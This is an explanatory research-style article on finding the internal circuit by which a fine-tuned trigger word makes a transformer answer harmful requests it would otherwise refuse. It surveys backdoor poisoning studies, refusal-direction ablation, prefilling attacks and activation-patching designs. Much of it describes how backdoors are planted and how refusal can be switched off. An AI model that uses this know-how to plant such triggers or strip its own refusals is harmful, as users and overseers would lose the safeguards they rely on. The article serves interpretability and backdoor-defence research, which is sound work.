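# Locating the circuit behind a trigger-conditioned compliance gate in a transformer

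## What is a compliance gate and what would count as finding it?

A compliance gate is the mechanism inside a language model by which a particular word or phrase in the prompt, called the trigger, makes the model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The gate forms during training, either by accident or because an attacker tampered with the training data.

Locating the gate means finding the parts of the network that do the switching. This is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a model does by examining its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with behavioural analysis, which studies only the model's inputs and outputs. Everything known about the compliance gate in its purest form comes from behavioural analysis.

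### How a transformer produces its next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gaperon-8B, a French and English model that much of the research on backdoors uses, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

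Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the components in each layer add their outputs to it. There are two main kinds of component. An attention head copies information between positions: it compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. An MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back into the stream. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

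$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream with that layer's attention output already added. Running the equation from the first layer to the last shows that the final vector is a sum: the original token vector plus whatever each head and each MLP wrote along the way. This is why researchers can hope to localize a behaviour at all. They can remove or replace one term and rerun the rest of the model. The terms are not independent, though, because every later component computes its own output from the altered stream.

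At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that only the last position has access to the entire prompt, because positions cannot attend to later ones. Any effect a trigger has on the first word of an answer must therefore reach the logits at that position. The model then appends the chosen token to its input and repeats the process, so the first word of the answer helps determine the second.

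### Refusal training and backdoors

A model learns to decline harmful requests after its initial training on internet text, when developers train it further on examples and ratings that favour refusal. This changes the same weights the model uses for everything else, and the network contains no separate filter that an auditor could inspect.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of a response, so a model that gets past those tokens without refusing may go on to comply. How far this effect extends depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method it was compared with.

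A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger. Attackers usually plant one by mixing altered examples with normal ones during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that change a classification label, backdoors that produce one fixed output, and jailbreak backdoors, which make the model answer harmful requests. Researchers score all of them by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the backdoored behaviour appears. Because the behaviours differ, an ASR of 90% can mean very different things in different studies.

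### The experiment that named the gate

In a typical jailbreak backdoor, the attacker supplies examples of harmful answers. In November 2025, three researchers reported that these examples are unnecessary. They fine-tuned models on a mostly ordinary dataset that contained no harmful answers. Some prompts included a trigger word, and the answer to each of those was just "Sure". The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests that were not in the fine-tuning data and that the original models had refused.

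The fine-tuned models began their answers with "Sure" almost 100% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never without it. The study's two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then produced harmful content on roughly 60 to 80% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the rate for the 1-billion-parameter model stayed below 15%. The choice of trigger word made no noticeable difference to these rates.

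Unlike the Llama models, GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI, said "Sure" and stopped, and its rate of harmful answers to triggered prompts was close to zero. The researchers credit its more extensive safety training. But GPT-3.5 may just have learned the training examples more literally, since they contained exactly that response, "Sure" followed by nothing. The fine-tuning procedure also differed between the two families. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-3.5's weights, so they can look for the answer only inside the Llama models.

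The researchers also removed every harmful prompt from the fine-tuning data, so that the trigger and "Sure" appeared only with harmless requests. The models still said "Sure" to nearly every triggered prompt. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered about 20% of triggered harmful requests with harmful content, against about 5% without the trigger, and GPT-3.5 again stayed near zero. Some of the effect therefore carries over from harmless requests to harmful ones. But most of it disappeared even though the models said "Sure" as reliably as before, which suggests that saying "Sure" and complying with the request are at least partly separate.

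The rate of "Sure" varied much less between repeated training runs than the rate of harmful answers did, so an analysis that explains the first may leave much of the second unexplained. The original models had refused the test prompts, so the harmful answers that the 1-billion-parameter model gave without the trigger probably reflect a general weakening of refusal by fine-tuning. A search for the gate has to exclude that weakening. An automated judge rated the harm, and the test sets were small, around 100 prompts for the Llama models, but the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts is too wide for either limitation to explain.

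The researchers compared the effect to an electronic switch and called it a gate, a word that describes the model's behaviour. They did not examine any attention heads, neurons or activations, and they left the mechanism to future work. Their input-output results are compatible with many mechanisms, including one in which the trigger only makes the model produce the word "Sure" and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

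### What finding it would mean

Interpretability researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit. They treat the model as a graph in which the nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output affects another. Because every component adds to the shared residual stream, almost any component can influence almost any later one, and the full graph is enormous. A circuit is a small part of it: a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a specific behaviour. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, write the search for one as an optimization problem. For a model $G$ and a dataset $D$ of prompts that exercise the behaviour, the aim is to find the circuit $C$ that solves

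$$\min_{C \subseteq G}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x; G)\ \|\ p(y \mid x; C)\big)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{|C|}{|G|} \le \tau.$$

The circuit should give nearly the same output probabilities as the whole model while containing at most a fraction $\tau$ of it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

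This formula would include too many components if applied literally to compliant answers. Even the components that produce grammatical English would be in the circuit, because the answers would be incoherent without them. To find the gate, researchers need to isolate the difference that the trigger makes, so they compare a triggered run (the model's computation on a prompt with the trigger) with a control run (its computation on a matched prompt without it).

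Finding the gate would mean identifying the components that read the trigger, those that carry its signal to the place where the answer forms, and those that turn refusal into compliance. It would also mean showing by intervention that they do so. One such intervention is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. If copying the proposed components' activations from the triggered run into the control run makes the model comply, they are sufficient for the switch. Another intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. The proposed components are necessary if ablating them in the triggered run brings refusal back.

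Finding the gate requires intervention, because many parts of a network are active when the trigger is present but don't affect the answer. These parts are detectors. A causal handle is a part that changes the behaviour when a researcher removes or adds it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's output language and found individual internal features that separated triggered from control text almost perfectly. However, how well a feature separated the two was a poor guide to whether it had any causal role.

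Necessity can also mislead, because a component may be necessary for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that, for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, knocking out one task's circuit often hurt an unrelated task about as much as knocking out the unrelated task's own circuit. A convincing account of the gate has to show that its components matter to the gate in particular.

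The usual methods also fit this behaviour poorly. Barez and colleagues observe that most circuit-discovery methods explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviours that unfold over many tokens remain hard to trace. A complete circuit for the token "Sure" could therefore explain only the start of a harmful answer that may run to hundreds of tokens.

### Where the evidence comes from

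As of late 2026, no one has published a circuit for the compliance-only gate. Current knowledge of how such a gate might work comes from three related areas of research.

The closest work is on jailbreak backdoors. Yu and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a one-word trigger, and searched for the attention heads responsible. Ablating 32 of roughly 1,000 heads in the Llama model cut the attack success rate from 76% to under 4%, but ablating the same number in the Qwen model cut it only from 79% to 54%. A version of this work is also listed at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

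Like the compliance gate, this jailbreak backdoor comes from fine-tuning and lets a single word turn refusal into a harmful answer. The main difference is that its training data included the harmful answers, so the heads that the researchers found may carry information about what to write as well as whether to comply. The method also ranks only attention heads, so it gives a partial list of components without the connections between them.

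*SafeSeek* tests newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. Its method learns a mask that keeps or removes each unit of the network, and it isolated a backdoor circuit that makes up 0.42% of the model. Removing that circuit cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general performance. The study's definition of a backdoor covers any output an attacker might choose, so the result is evidence that backdoor circuits can be small and removable, but only indirect evidence about compliance.

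The most detailed circuits come from harmless backdoors that switch the output language. The developers of the Gaperon models planted such backdoors during pre-training. A three-word Latin trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Kulumba and colleagues studied these backdoors because planting harmful triggers can damage a model's behaviour beyond the trigger itself, and because a shift from English to French is much easier to measure than a shift from safe to unsafe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they traced the French trigger from attention heads in the early layers, through a signal that persists across the middle layers, to the last MLP, which raises the scores of French words. A full account of the compliance gate would trace roughly the same kind of path, from the trigger to the change in output.

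Kulumba and colleagues argue that the same outline should apply more widely, because any backdoor has to detect its trigger, pass a signal forward and redirect the output. This plausibly describes what a backdoor must do, but it doesn't identify the components that do it. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the heads that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with the heads the model uses for output language in general. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components or need their own. The Gaperon backdoors also date from pre-training, whereas the compliance gate came from a short round of fine-tuning on models that had already learned to refuse, and it is unclear how much this difference matters.

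Other studies look for the mechanism behind refusal rather than compliance. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed a direction in the residual stream from the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing that direction disabled refusal across a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The literature review in *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

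That separation matters for the gate because a trigger could in principle act on either signal. These refusal experiments show what a compliance gate might have to switch off or bypass, but none of them involves a trigger, so they don't show how one word in a prompt could come to do it.

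## Where between trigger and answer could the gate act?

A trigger that turns refusal into compliance has to disrupt or overpower the process that normally leads from a harmful request to a refusal. That process has roughly three stages. The model detects that the request is harmful, its components write a refusal signal into the residual stream, and this signal raises the scores of words that begin a refusal, such as "I cannot". Most of what researchers know about these stages comes from models without backdoors, but it narrows down what a compliance gate could do.

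### From a harmful request to a refusal

Much of this research builds on the refusal direction from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In symbols, with $h$ for the residual stream at one layer and token position, it is

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmless}}[h(x)].$$

The projection of an activation $h$ onto the direction $r$ measures how strongly the signal is present. Researchers ablate the direction by subtracting this projection from $h$, which gives $h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$.

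This definition leaves open what the direction represents. Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) by studying prompts that models wrongly answer or refuse. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful prompts that the model answered resembled those for harmful prompts that it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless prompts that it answered. Harmfulness can therefore be read from the activations at the earlier position, and refusal at the later one.

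Zhao and colleagues then asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The effect of the harmfulness direction is the stronger evidence, because "No" is also a way to refuse and the refusal direction may simply have promoted that word.

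The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found something similar in Sarvam-30B, a multilingual mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised MLPs. At every layer, the change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal had an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction. The harm signal was clearest in the middle layers, whereas the refusal change kept growing until the last one. But adding the harm direction at a middle layer during every step of generation produced refusals on 65% of the harmful prompts that the model had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. Later layers evidently convert the harm signal into the refusal change.

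A low cosine is weak evidence on its own. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, also measured a cosine of about 0.1 and at first concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but later withdrew that conclusion. Harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, which the model refused by mistake, had distorted the measurement. When Kwon varied harm and vocabulary independently, refusal mainly followed harm. The case for two separate stages therefore rests more on the steering experiments than on the geometry.

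In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) asked which components carry out each stage. They studied 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after post-training, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse, for a total of 36 checkpoints. They trained probes (small classifiers) to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only what one attention block or one MLP adds to the residual stream. Probes on attention outputs separated the prompts better than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 checkpoints, and the gap was largest in the early layers.

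To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues converted the residual stream into logits partway through the network, as if the model ended there, and computed a refusal score:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z(h)$ is the set of logits, $\mathcal{R}$ a list of words typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ a list typical of compliance. The amount by which a component raises this score is the amount of refusal it writes. In all 18 post-trained models, MLPs wrote more harm-specific refusal than attention did. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the positive MLP contribution, up from 23% before post-training.

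The probes for harm, by contrast, were no better after post-training than before. Models can apparently already tell harmful requests from harmless ones after pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches them to act on the difference. A compliance backdoor also comes from a short round of fine-tuning, which seems more likely to alter the newer link between recognizing harm and refusing than to erase the older ability to recognize harm.

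Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that, in four models, attention supplied most of the signal that distinguished harmful from harmless content along the refusal direction, while some MLPs reduced it. This result and Weng and colleagues' probably describe successive parts of the same process, although the two conclusions about components look opposed. Siu and colleagues analyzed only the components before a middle layer, where they computed the direction, whereas the refusal writing in Weng and colleagues' study happens mostly near the end of the network.

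Siu and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from the outputs of 28 to 48% of the blocks before that middle layer had 88 to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream there. These blocks are a small part of the whole network, but they still include 10 to 13 complete attention blocks and MLPs, each with many heads or thousands of neurons. In Qwen3-4B, removing the direction from only the remaining blocks still produced harmful answers to about 35% of harmful prompts, so refusal in that model has some redundancy.

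That redundancy does not make refusal robust. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept that refusal involves several directions but found that ablating just one disabled refusal in four models. All six kinds of jailbreak prompt they tested also weakened this direction, by up to 83%. A trigger might likewise disable refusal without switching off every part of the mechanism.

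### Heads that connect harm to refusal

If a model can represent harm without refusing, some components must turn that representation into a refusal. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, searched for them in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using political censorship and the refusal of harmful requests as test cases. In each model, one attention head in a middle layer appeared to start the process, and later heads strengthened the signal. Frank calls the first head a gate, but "routing head" is a safer name here because the head is part of ordinary refusal and involves no backdoor trigger.

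The routing head is easy to miss. In Qwen3-8B, it ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, because it acts mostly through later heads. Knocking it out weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested. The effect on models' responses was much smaller. In Phi-4-mini, human annotators counted 33 refusals in 33 responses from the unaltered model, and 32 in 33 after an intervention on the routing head alone. Intervening on ten heads spread across the layers cut the count to 8.

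This is compatible with the finding that removing a single direction disables refusal, if many heads write to that direction. Losing one head would then hardly matter, but removing the direction would cancel the contributions of all of them. A compliance gate whose trigger silenced only one refusal head would therefore probably not disable refusal.

Other studies found the relevant heads in different layers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers, and removing them reduced refusal more than removing random heads did. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) identified early heads that respond to ordinary harmful prompts but become inactive under a jailbreak, and middle-layer heads that stay active in both cases. Since the models and methods differ, an auditor can't assume that a head found in one study will be in the same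 place in another model.

### Four hypotheses

A trigger could act at any of these stages. There are at least four possibilities, and each predicts different internal signals in the model.

**Hidden harm.** The trigger could prevent the model from registering that the request is harmful. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), which introduced the compliance-only backdoor, puts the trigger at the end of the user's prompt. Positions cannot attend to later ones, so every activation before the trigger, including any harm signal, is identical in the triggered and control runs. The trigger could only stop later positions from picking up that signal.

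Something like this happens with adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker optimises to make an unmodified model comply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but adding the suffix shifted their attention to the suffix and sharply reduced their contribution to refusal. A random suffix did not have this effect. A backdoor trigger could draw attention away from the instruction in the same heads, but the harm would still be readable at the instruction's tokens. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* offers some evidence against outright erasure of the harm signal. According to its summary, a model's internal judgement of harm survived fine-tuning that taught it to accept harmful instructions.

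**Blocked refusal.** The model could recognise the harm while the trigger stops the refusal signal from forming, or cancels it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in poorly aligned reasoning models. A probe trained to predict refusal gave high scores through most of the chain of thought, then low ones at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers attributed the drop to a small set of attention heads, and ablating about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

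Those models had no trigger, but they show that a few heads can undo a refusal late in the computation. Kompella and Mahajan found similar opposition in Sarvam-30B, where halving the output of the last attention layer restored refusal on 54% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered. If ordinary models already contain components that work against refusal, a trigger would only have to strengthen them.

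In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues reported that a jailbreak backdoor's trigger lowered the projection onto the refusal direction in 95 of 100 matched pairs. They did not intervene on the projection, so this correlation does not show that the drop caused the compliance.

**Direct push.** The trigger could leave harm recognition and the refusal signal alone and raise the scores of compliant words above those of refusal words. The French backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced ends with a direct push of this kind, in the last MLP. That backdoor is harmless and has no refusal to overcome, so it shows only that a trigger can act on the output this way.

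**Text relay.** The trigger could act only by making the model start its answer with "Sure", through any of the routes above. The rest of the answer would then follow from that word, because the model continues the text it has already begun. The relay differs from the other routes in that the trigger has no further influence once the word is written.

The predictions below assume each hypothesis holds in its pure form. They compare a triggered run with a control run on the same harmful request.

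| Hypothesis | Harm probe after the trigger | Refusal direction | Late logits | Effect of the trigger when "Sure" is forced in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm | Falls | Falls, because its input is missing | Resemble those for a harmless request | More harmful answers |
| Blocked refusal | Stays high | Falls | Refusal words never rise, or rise and then drop | More harmful answers |
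| Direct push | Stays high | Stays high | Refusal words rise, but compliant words overtake them | More harmful answers, if the push lasts beyond the first word |
| Text relay | Stays high | May fall before the first word; no difference afterwards | Differ at the first word only | None |

The column for the refusal direction needs the most care. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this direction largely encodes the words of a refusal. If so, anything that makes "Sure" the next word could lower the projection just before it, and a drop would fit all four hypotheses. A stronger test is to restore a missing signal. Under the hidden harm hypothesis, restoring the harm signal in the triggered run should bring refusal back. Under the blocked refusal hypothesis, it should do little, and the researcher would have to restore the refusal signal itself. Enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse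 harmless requests too, so the researcher has to check that the same dose doesn't have this effect.

A real gate may also combine these mechanisms, because fine-tuning can change the weights at any stage, or at several, to make "Sure" more likely.

### Why one word might be enough

In the relay, a single word would carry a model past its safety training. The main reason to take this idea seriously is that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer, a pattern known as shallow safety alignment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* measured this by comparing safety-trained models with their base models. The two models' predictions differed strongly for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that.

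In the same study, the researchers prefilled answers, supplying the opening words and letting the model continue. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful output for 69% of harmful instructions, but only 2% when the prefilled opening was an apologetic refusal. Safety-trained models went from almost no harmful answers to more than 50% as the researchers prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer. Much of a model's refusal behavior thus depends on whether its answer begins with a refusal.

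The researchers blamed the training data. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to comply and then turns into a refusal, so the model gets little practice at changing course. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, added a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal is under way, even a base model predicts the rest of it with confidence, and training has little left to correct. If the model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights, at the start of safety training, is smaller than

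$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ bounds how quickly the logits respond to changes in the weights. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the training signal, and the updates concentrate on the opening words. The theorem describes an idealised case. In the Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probabilities rose after the first few tokens but settled around 0.5, well short of certainty.

Kwon studied the internal effects of forcing an affirmative opening in small models without a backdoor. The forced words come after the prompt, so they cannot change the harm signal in it. A probe of that signal scored the requests that the model went on to answer as high as those it normally refuses. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon added the harm direction back at different points in the answer. Adding it over the first half of a short response restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it everywhere.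 Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6% of cases, and adding it at the first token alone did so in 9%. The outcome seems to depend on the first several tokens together, so a relay through "Sure" would also depend on the words right after it.

Kwon also tested whether the model continues to rely on the forced opening. Cutting attention from early answer tokens to those words raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while an equal cut elsewhere in the prompt had no such effect. The same cut in the base model, which has no refusal training, reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. A model's tendency to stay with a compliant opening therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to continue text more than the failure of a safety mechanism. If the relay hypothesis is right, much of the gate would consist of ordinary text continuation, and only the part that produces "Sure" would be specific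 to the backdoor.

The effect of a one-word opening depends on the word and the model. Adding the harm direction reversed the effect of a forced opening in 86% of cases when the opening was very short, but in only 6 to 12% when it was long and committed the model to detailed instructions. "Sure" is also very short. Models also differ in how deep their safety training goes. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but the staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* made models more resistant to prefilled openings.

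The harm signal also persists further into an answer than the model's behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. Probes detected harm clearly at those tokens, but much less clearly at the answer's ordinary words.

### Forcing the first word

Researchers can test the relay, in which the trigger acts only through the answer's first word, without locating any component. They run the backdoored model with and without the trigger, and in each case either force the first word to be "Sure" or leave it free. When the word is forced, the answers begin identically with and without the trigger, so if the relay is correct, the trigger should make no further difference.

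Let $H(t, w)$ be the share of harmful answers, where $t$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, and $w$ is the first word. With the trigger present, the models in the original study began with "Sure" almost every time anyway, so $H(1, \text{free})$ is close to $H(1, \text{Sure})$. The total effect of the trigger then splits into two parts:

$$H(1, \text{free}) - H(0, \text{free}) \approx \underbrace{H(1, \text{Sure}) - H(0, \text{Sure})}_{\text{direct effect of the trigger}} + \underbrace{H(0, \text{Sure}) - H(0, \text{free})}_{\text{effect of the word}}.$$

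In a pure relay, the trigger affects the answer only through "Sure", so its direct effect is zero. Forcing "Sure" without the trigger should then make the Llama models in the original study give harmful answers about as often as the trigger did, on roughly 60 to 80% of requests. If forcing the word produced harmful answers on only 30%, the trigger would also have to have an effect that doesn't depend on "Sure".

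Tan and colleagues propose a similar split, into the probability of "Sure" given the trigger and the probability of a harmful output given "Sure". Their models almost never produced "Sure" without the trigger, so a researcher can't tell from ordinary outputs whether a harmful output depends on the word or on the trigger. Separating the two effects requires forcing the model to begin its answer with "Sure" when the trigger is absent.

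The trigger could keep acting because it stays in the model's context. When the model generates the second or fiftieth word of the answer, its attention heads can still attend to the trigger as easily as to any other part of the prompt. The forced token "Sure" is the same in both conditions, but the residual stream at its position is not, since heads there may already have copied information from the trigger. Later positions can then read that information from the position of "Sure" without attending to the trigger directly.

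If the test shows a direct effect, a researcher could look for its route by cutting attention from the answer positions to the trigger, as Kwon did for forced openings. If harmful answers dropped, that would show that the model continues to attend to the trigger while answering. If they didn't drop, the result would be harder to interpret, because the signal could have moved to the formatting tokens between the trigger and the answer before the cut took effect.

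Some practical problems can spoil the comparison. If the model complies almost every time after a forced "Sure", a direct effect of the trigger would not show up. The poisoned training examples also ended right after "Sure", so the trigger may make the model more likely to stop there. That would lower the rate of harmful answers without any return of refusal, so the researcher should count answers that stop after one word separately from refusals. Kwon also found that a harmless, unrelated opening lowered the projection onto the harm direction even more than an affirmative one did, so measurements at the forced word partly reflect which word is there. This is a problem when comparing a forced word with a free one, but not when comparing the two forced conditions.

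The researcher can also run the test in reverse, keeping the trigger but forcing a neutral first word. Under a pure relay, refusal should return to the level of a control run with the same opening, while under the other hypotheses the trigger could still produce harmful answers.

Without harmful prompts in the fine-tuning data, the smaller Llama model said "Sure" just as reliably but complied far less often, which counts against a pure relay. The word may still matter more in the version trained on harmful prompts, because the two rounds of fine-tuning could have weakened refusal to different degrees, so the forced-word test would have to be run on each model separately.

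## Which prompts and measurements isolate the gate?

The forced-word test can show that the trigger affects more than the first word, but it doesn't identify any components. Researchers look for those by comparing the model's activations on two prompts, and which components they find depends on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching activations between these runs identifies components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses components that recognise political leaders in general or prepare to name a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

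Even a small change to the prompts can alter which components patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used a sentence in which John and Mary go to an office and John gives a book to someone. GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word, and earlier research had found three attention heads that copy her name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of John, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the earlier "John and Mary" instead.

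Comparing a harmful request with and without the trigger should reveal the compliance gate, but also components that respond to any extra word and components that make the model say "Sure" to everything. Comparing a triggered harmful request with a triggered harmless one reveals every component that responds to harm. Combining the two comparisons rules out most of the irrelevant components.

### The four-cell design

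The combined design uses four kinds of prompt. Each contains either a harmful request that the model normally refuses or a harmless one that it normally answers, with or without the trigger.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Shows the switch from refusal to compliance | Shows what the trigger does when there is no refusal to overcome |
| **No trigger** | Shows how much refusal survived fine-tuning | Shows how the model treats ordinary requests |

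Let $m$ be any measurement of how strongly the model leans toward compliance. The interaction is the trigger's effect on harmful requests minus its effect on harmless ones:

$$\begin{aligned} I = {} & [m(\text{trigger, harmful}) - m(\text{no trigger, harmful})] \\ & - [m(\text{trigger, harmless}) - m(\text{no trigger, harmless})]. \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the untriggered harmful cell removes any general weakening of refusal from fine-tuning, since that weakening is present with or without the trigger. Subtracting the trigger's effect on harmless requests, measured against the untriggered harmless cell, removes whatever the trigger does to every prompt, such as adding a word or making "Sure" more likely.

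The interaction also equals how much the trigger narrows the gap in compliance between harmless and harmful requests. If the trigger hid the harm completely, the model would comply equally with both kinds of request, and $I$ would equal the whole gap. A trigger that blocks refusal should also narrow the gap, because a harmless request produces little refusal to block. A direct push toward compliant words would raise compliance equally for both, so the interaction would be close to zero.

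The original compliance-gate experiment covers only half of this design, because Tan and colleagues tested their models only on harmful requests, with and without the trigger. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the trigger acts specifically on refusal or makes the model more likely to comply with any request. The main experiment's fine-tuning data never paired the trigger with a harmless request, so nothing in it would have taught the model to limit the effect to harmful ones. The models trained without harmful prompts said "Sure" just as reliably, which suggests that this part of the behaviour does not depend on harm.

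Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, came closer to the full design with a backdoor unrelated to refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer science questions incorrectly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The attack worked on 80.9% of triggered prompts in those contexts. Accuracy stayed at about 94% when the trigger was absent or appeared in other contexts.

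The researchers wanted to find the training examples responsible for the backdoor, not the components. One method ranked examples by how closely their internal representations matched those of the test prompts. It wrongly selected 21% of the examples in which the trigger appeared with a correct answer, about twice the rate for random selection. The method was partly detecting the trigger instead of the backdoor, which the researchers could see only because they had included examples where the trigger has no effect. A search for components can likewise pick out ones that detect the trigger instead of ones that implement the backdoor.

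The harmful and harmless requests should match in topic, wording and length, because alarming vocabulary can distort the interaction, as it did in Kwon's early measurements. Harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake make a useful extra column. If the trigger makes the model comply with these too, the gate probably acts on refusal and not on the recognition of harm.

Researchers should also exclude harmful requests that the backdoored model answers even without the trigger, because the gate has no refusal to switch off in those cases.

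### When a uniform push looks like a gate

The interaction can be misleading if $m$ is a probability. Consider an invented example in which a model always begins its answer with either a compliant opening or a refusal. Let $m$ be the logit of the compliant opening minus the logit of the refusal. The probability of compliance is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Without the trigger, $m$ is −4 for harmful requests and +5 for harmless ones. In one version of the model, the trigger adds 6 to both, which is a uniform push toward compliance. In the other version, it adds 6 only for harmful requests.

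| | Harmful, no trigger | Harmful, trigger | Harmless, no trigger | Harmless, trigger | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform push**, logits | −4 | +2 | +5 | +11 | 0 |
| **Uniform push**, probability | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.99998 | 0.856 |
| **Harm-specific gate**, logits | −4 | +2 | +5 | +5 | 6 |
| **Harm-specific gate**, probability | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.863 |

The uniform push has the same effect on the logits for harmful and harmless requests, but in probabilities it looks like a gate that opens only for harmful ones. It raises compliance by 86 percentage points on harmful requests and by less than one point on harmless ones, because the model already answers almost all harmless requests without the trigger. Behavioural data would hardly help to distinguish the uniform push from such a gate, since an auditor should expect less than one refusal per 100 harmless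 prompts from either version, with or without the trigger.

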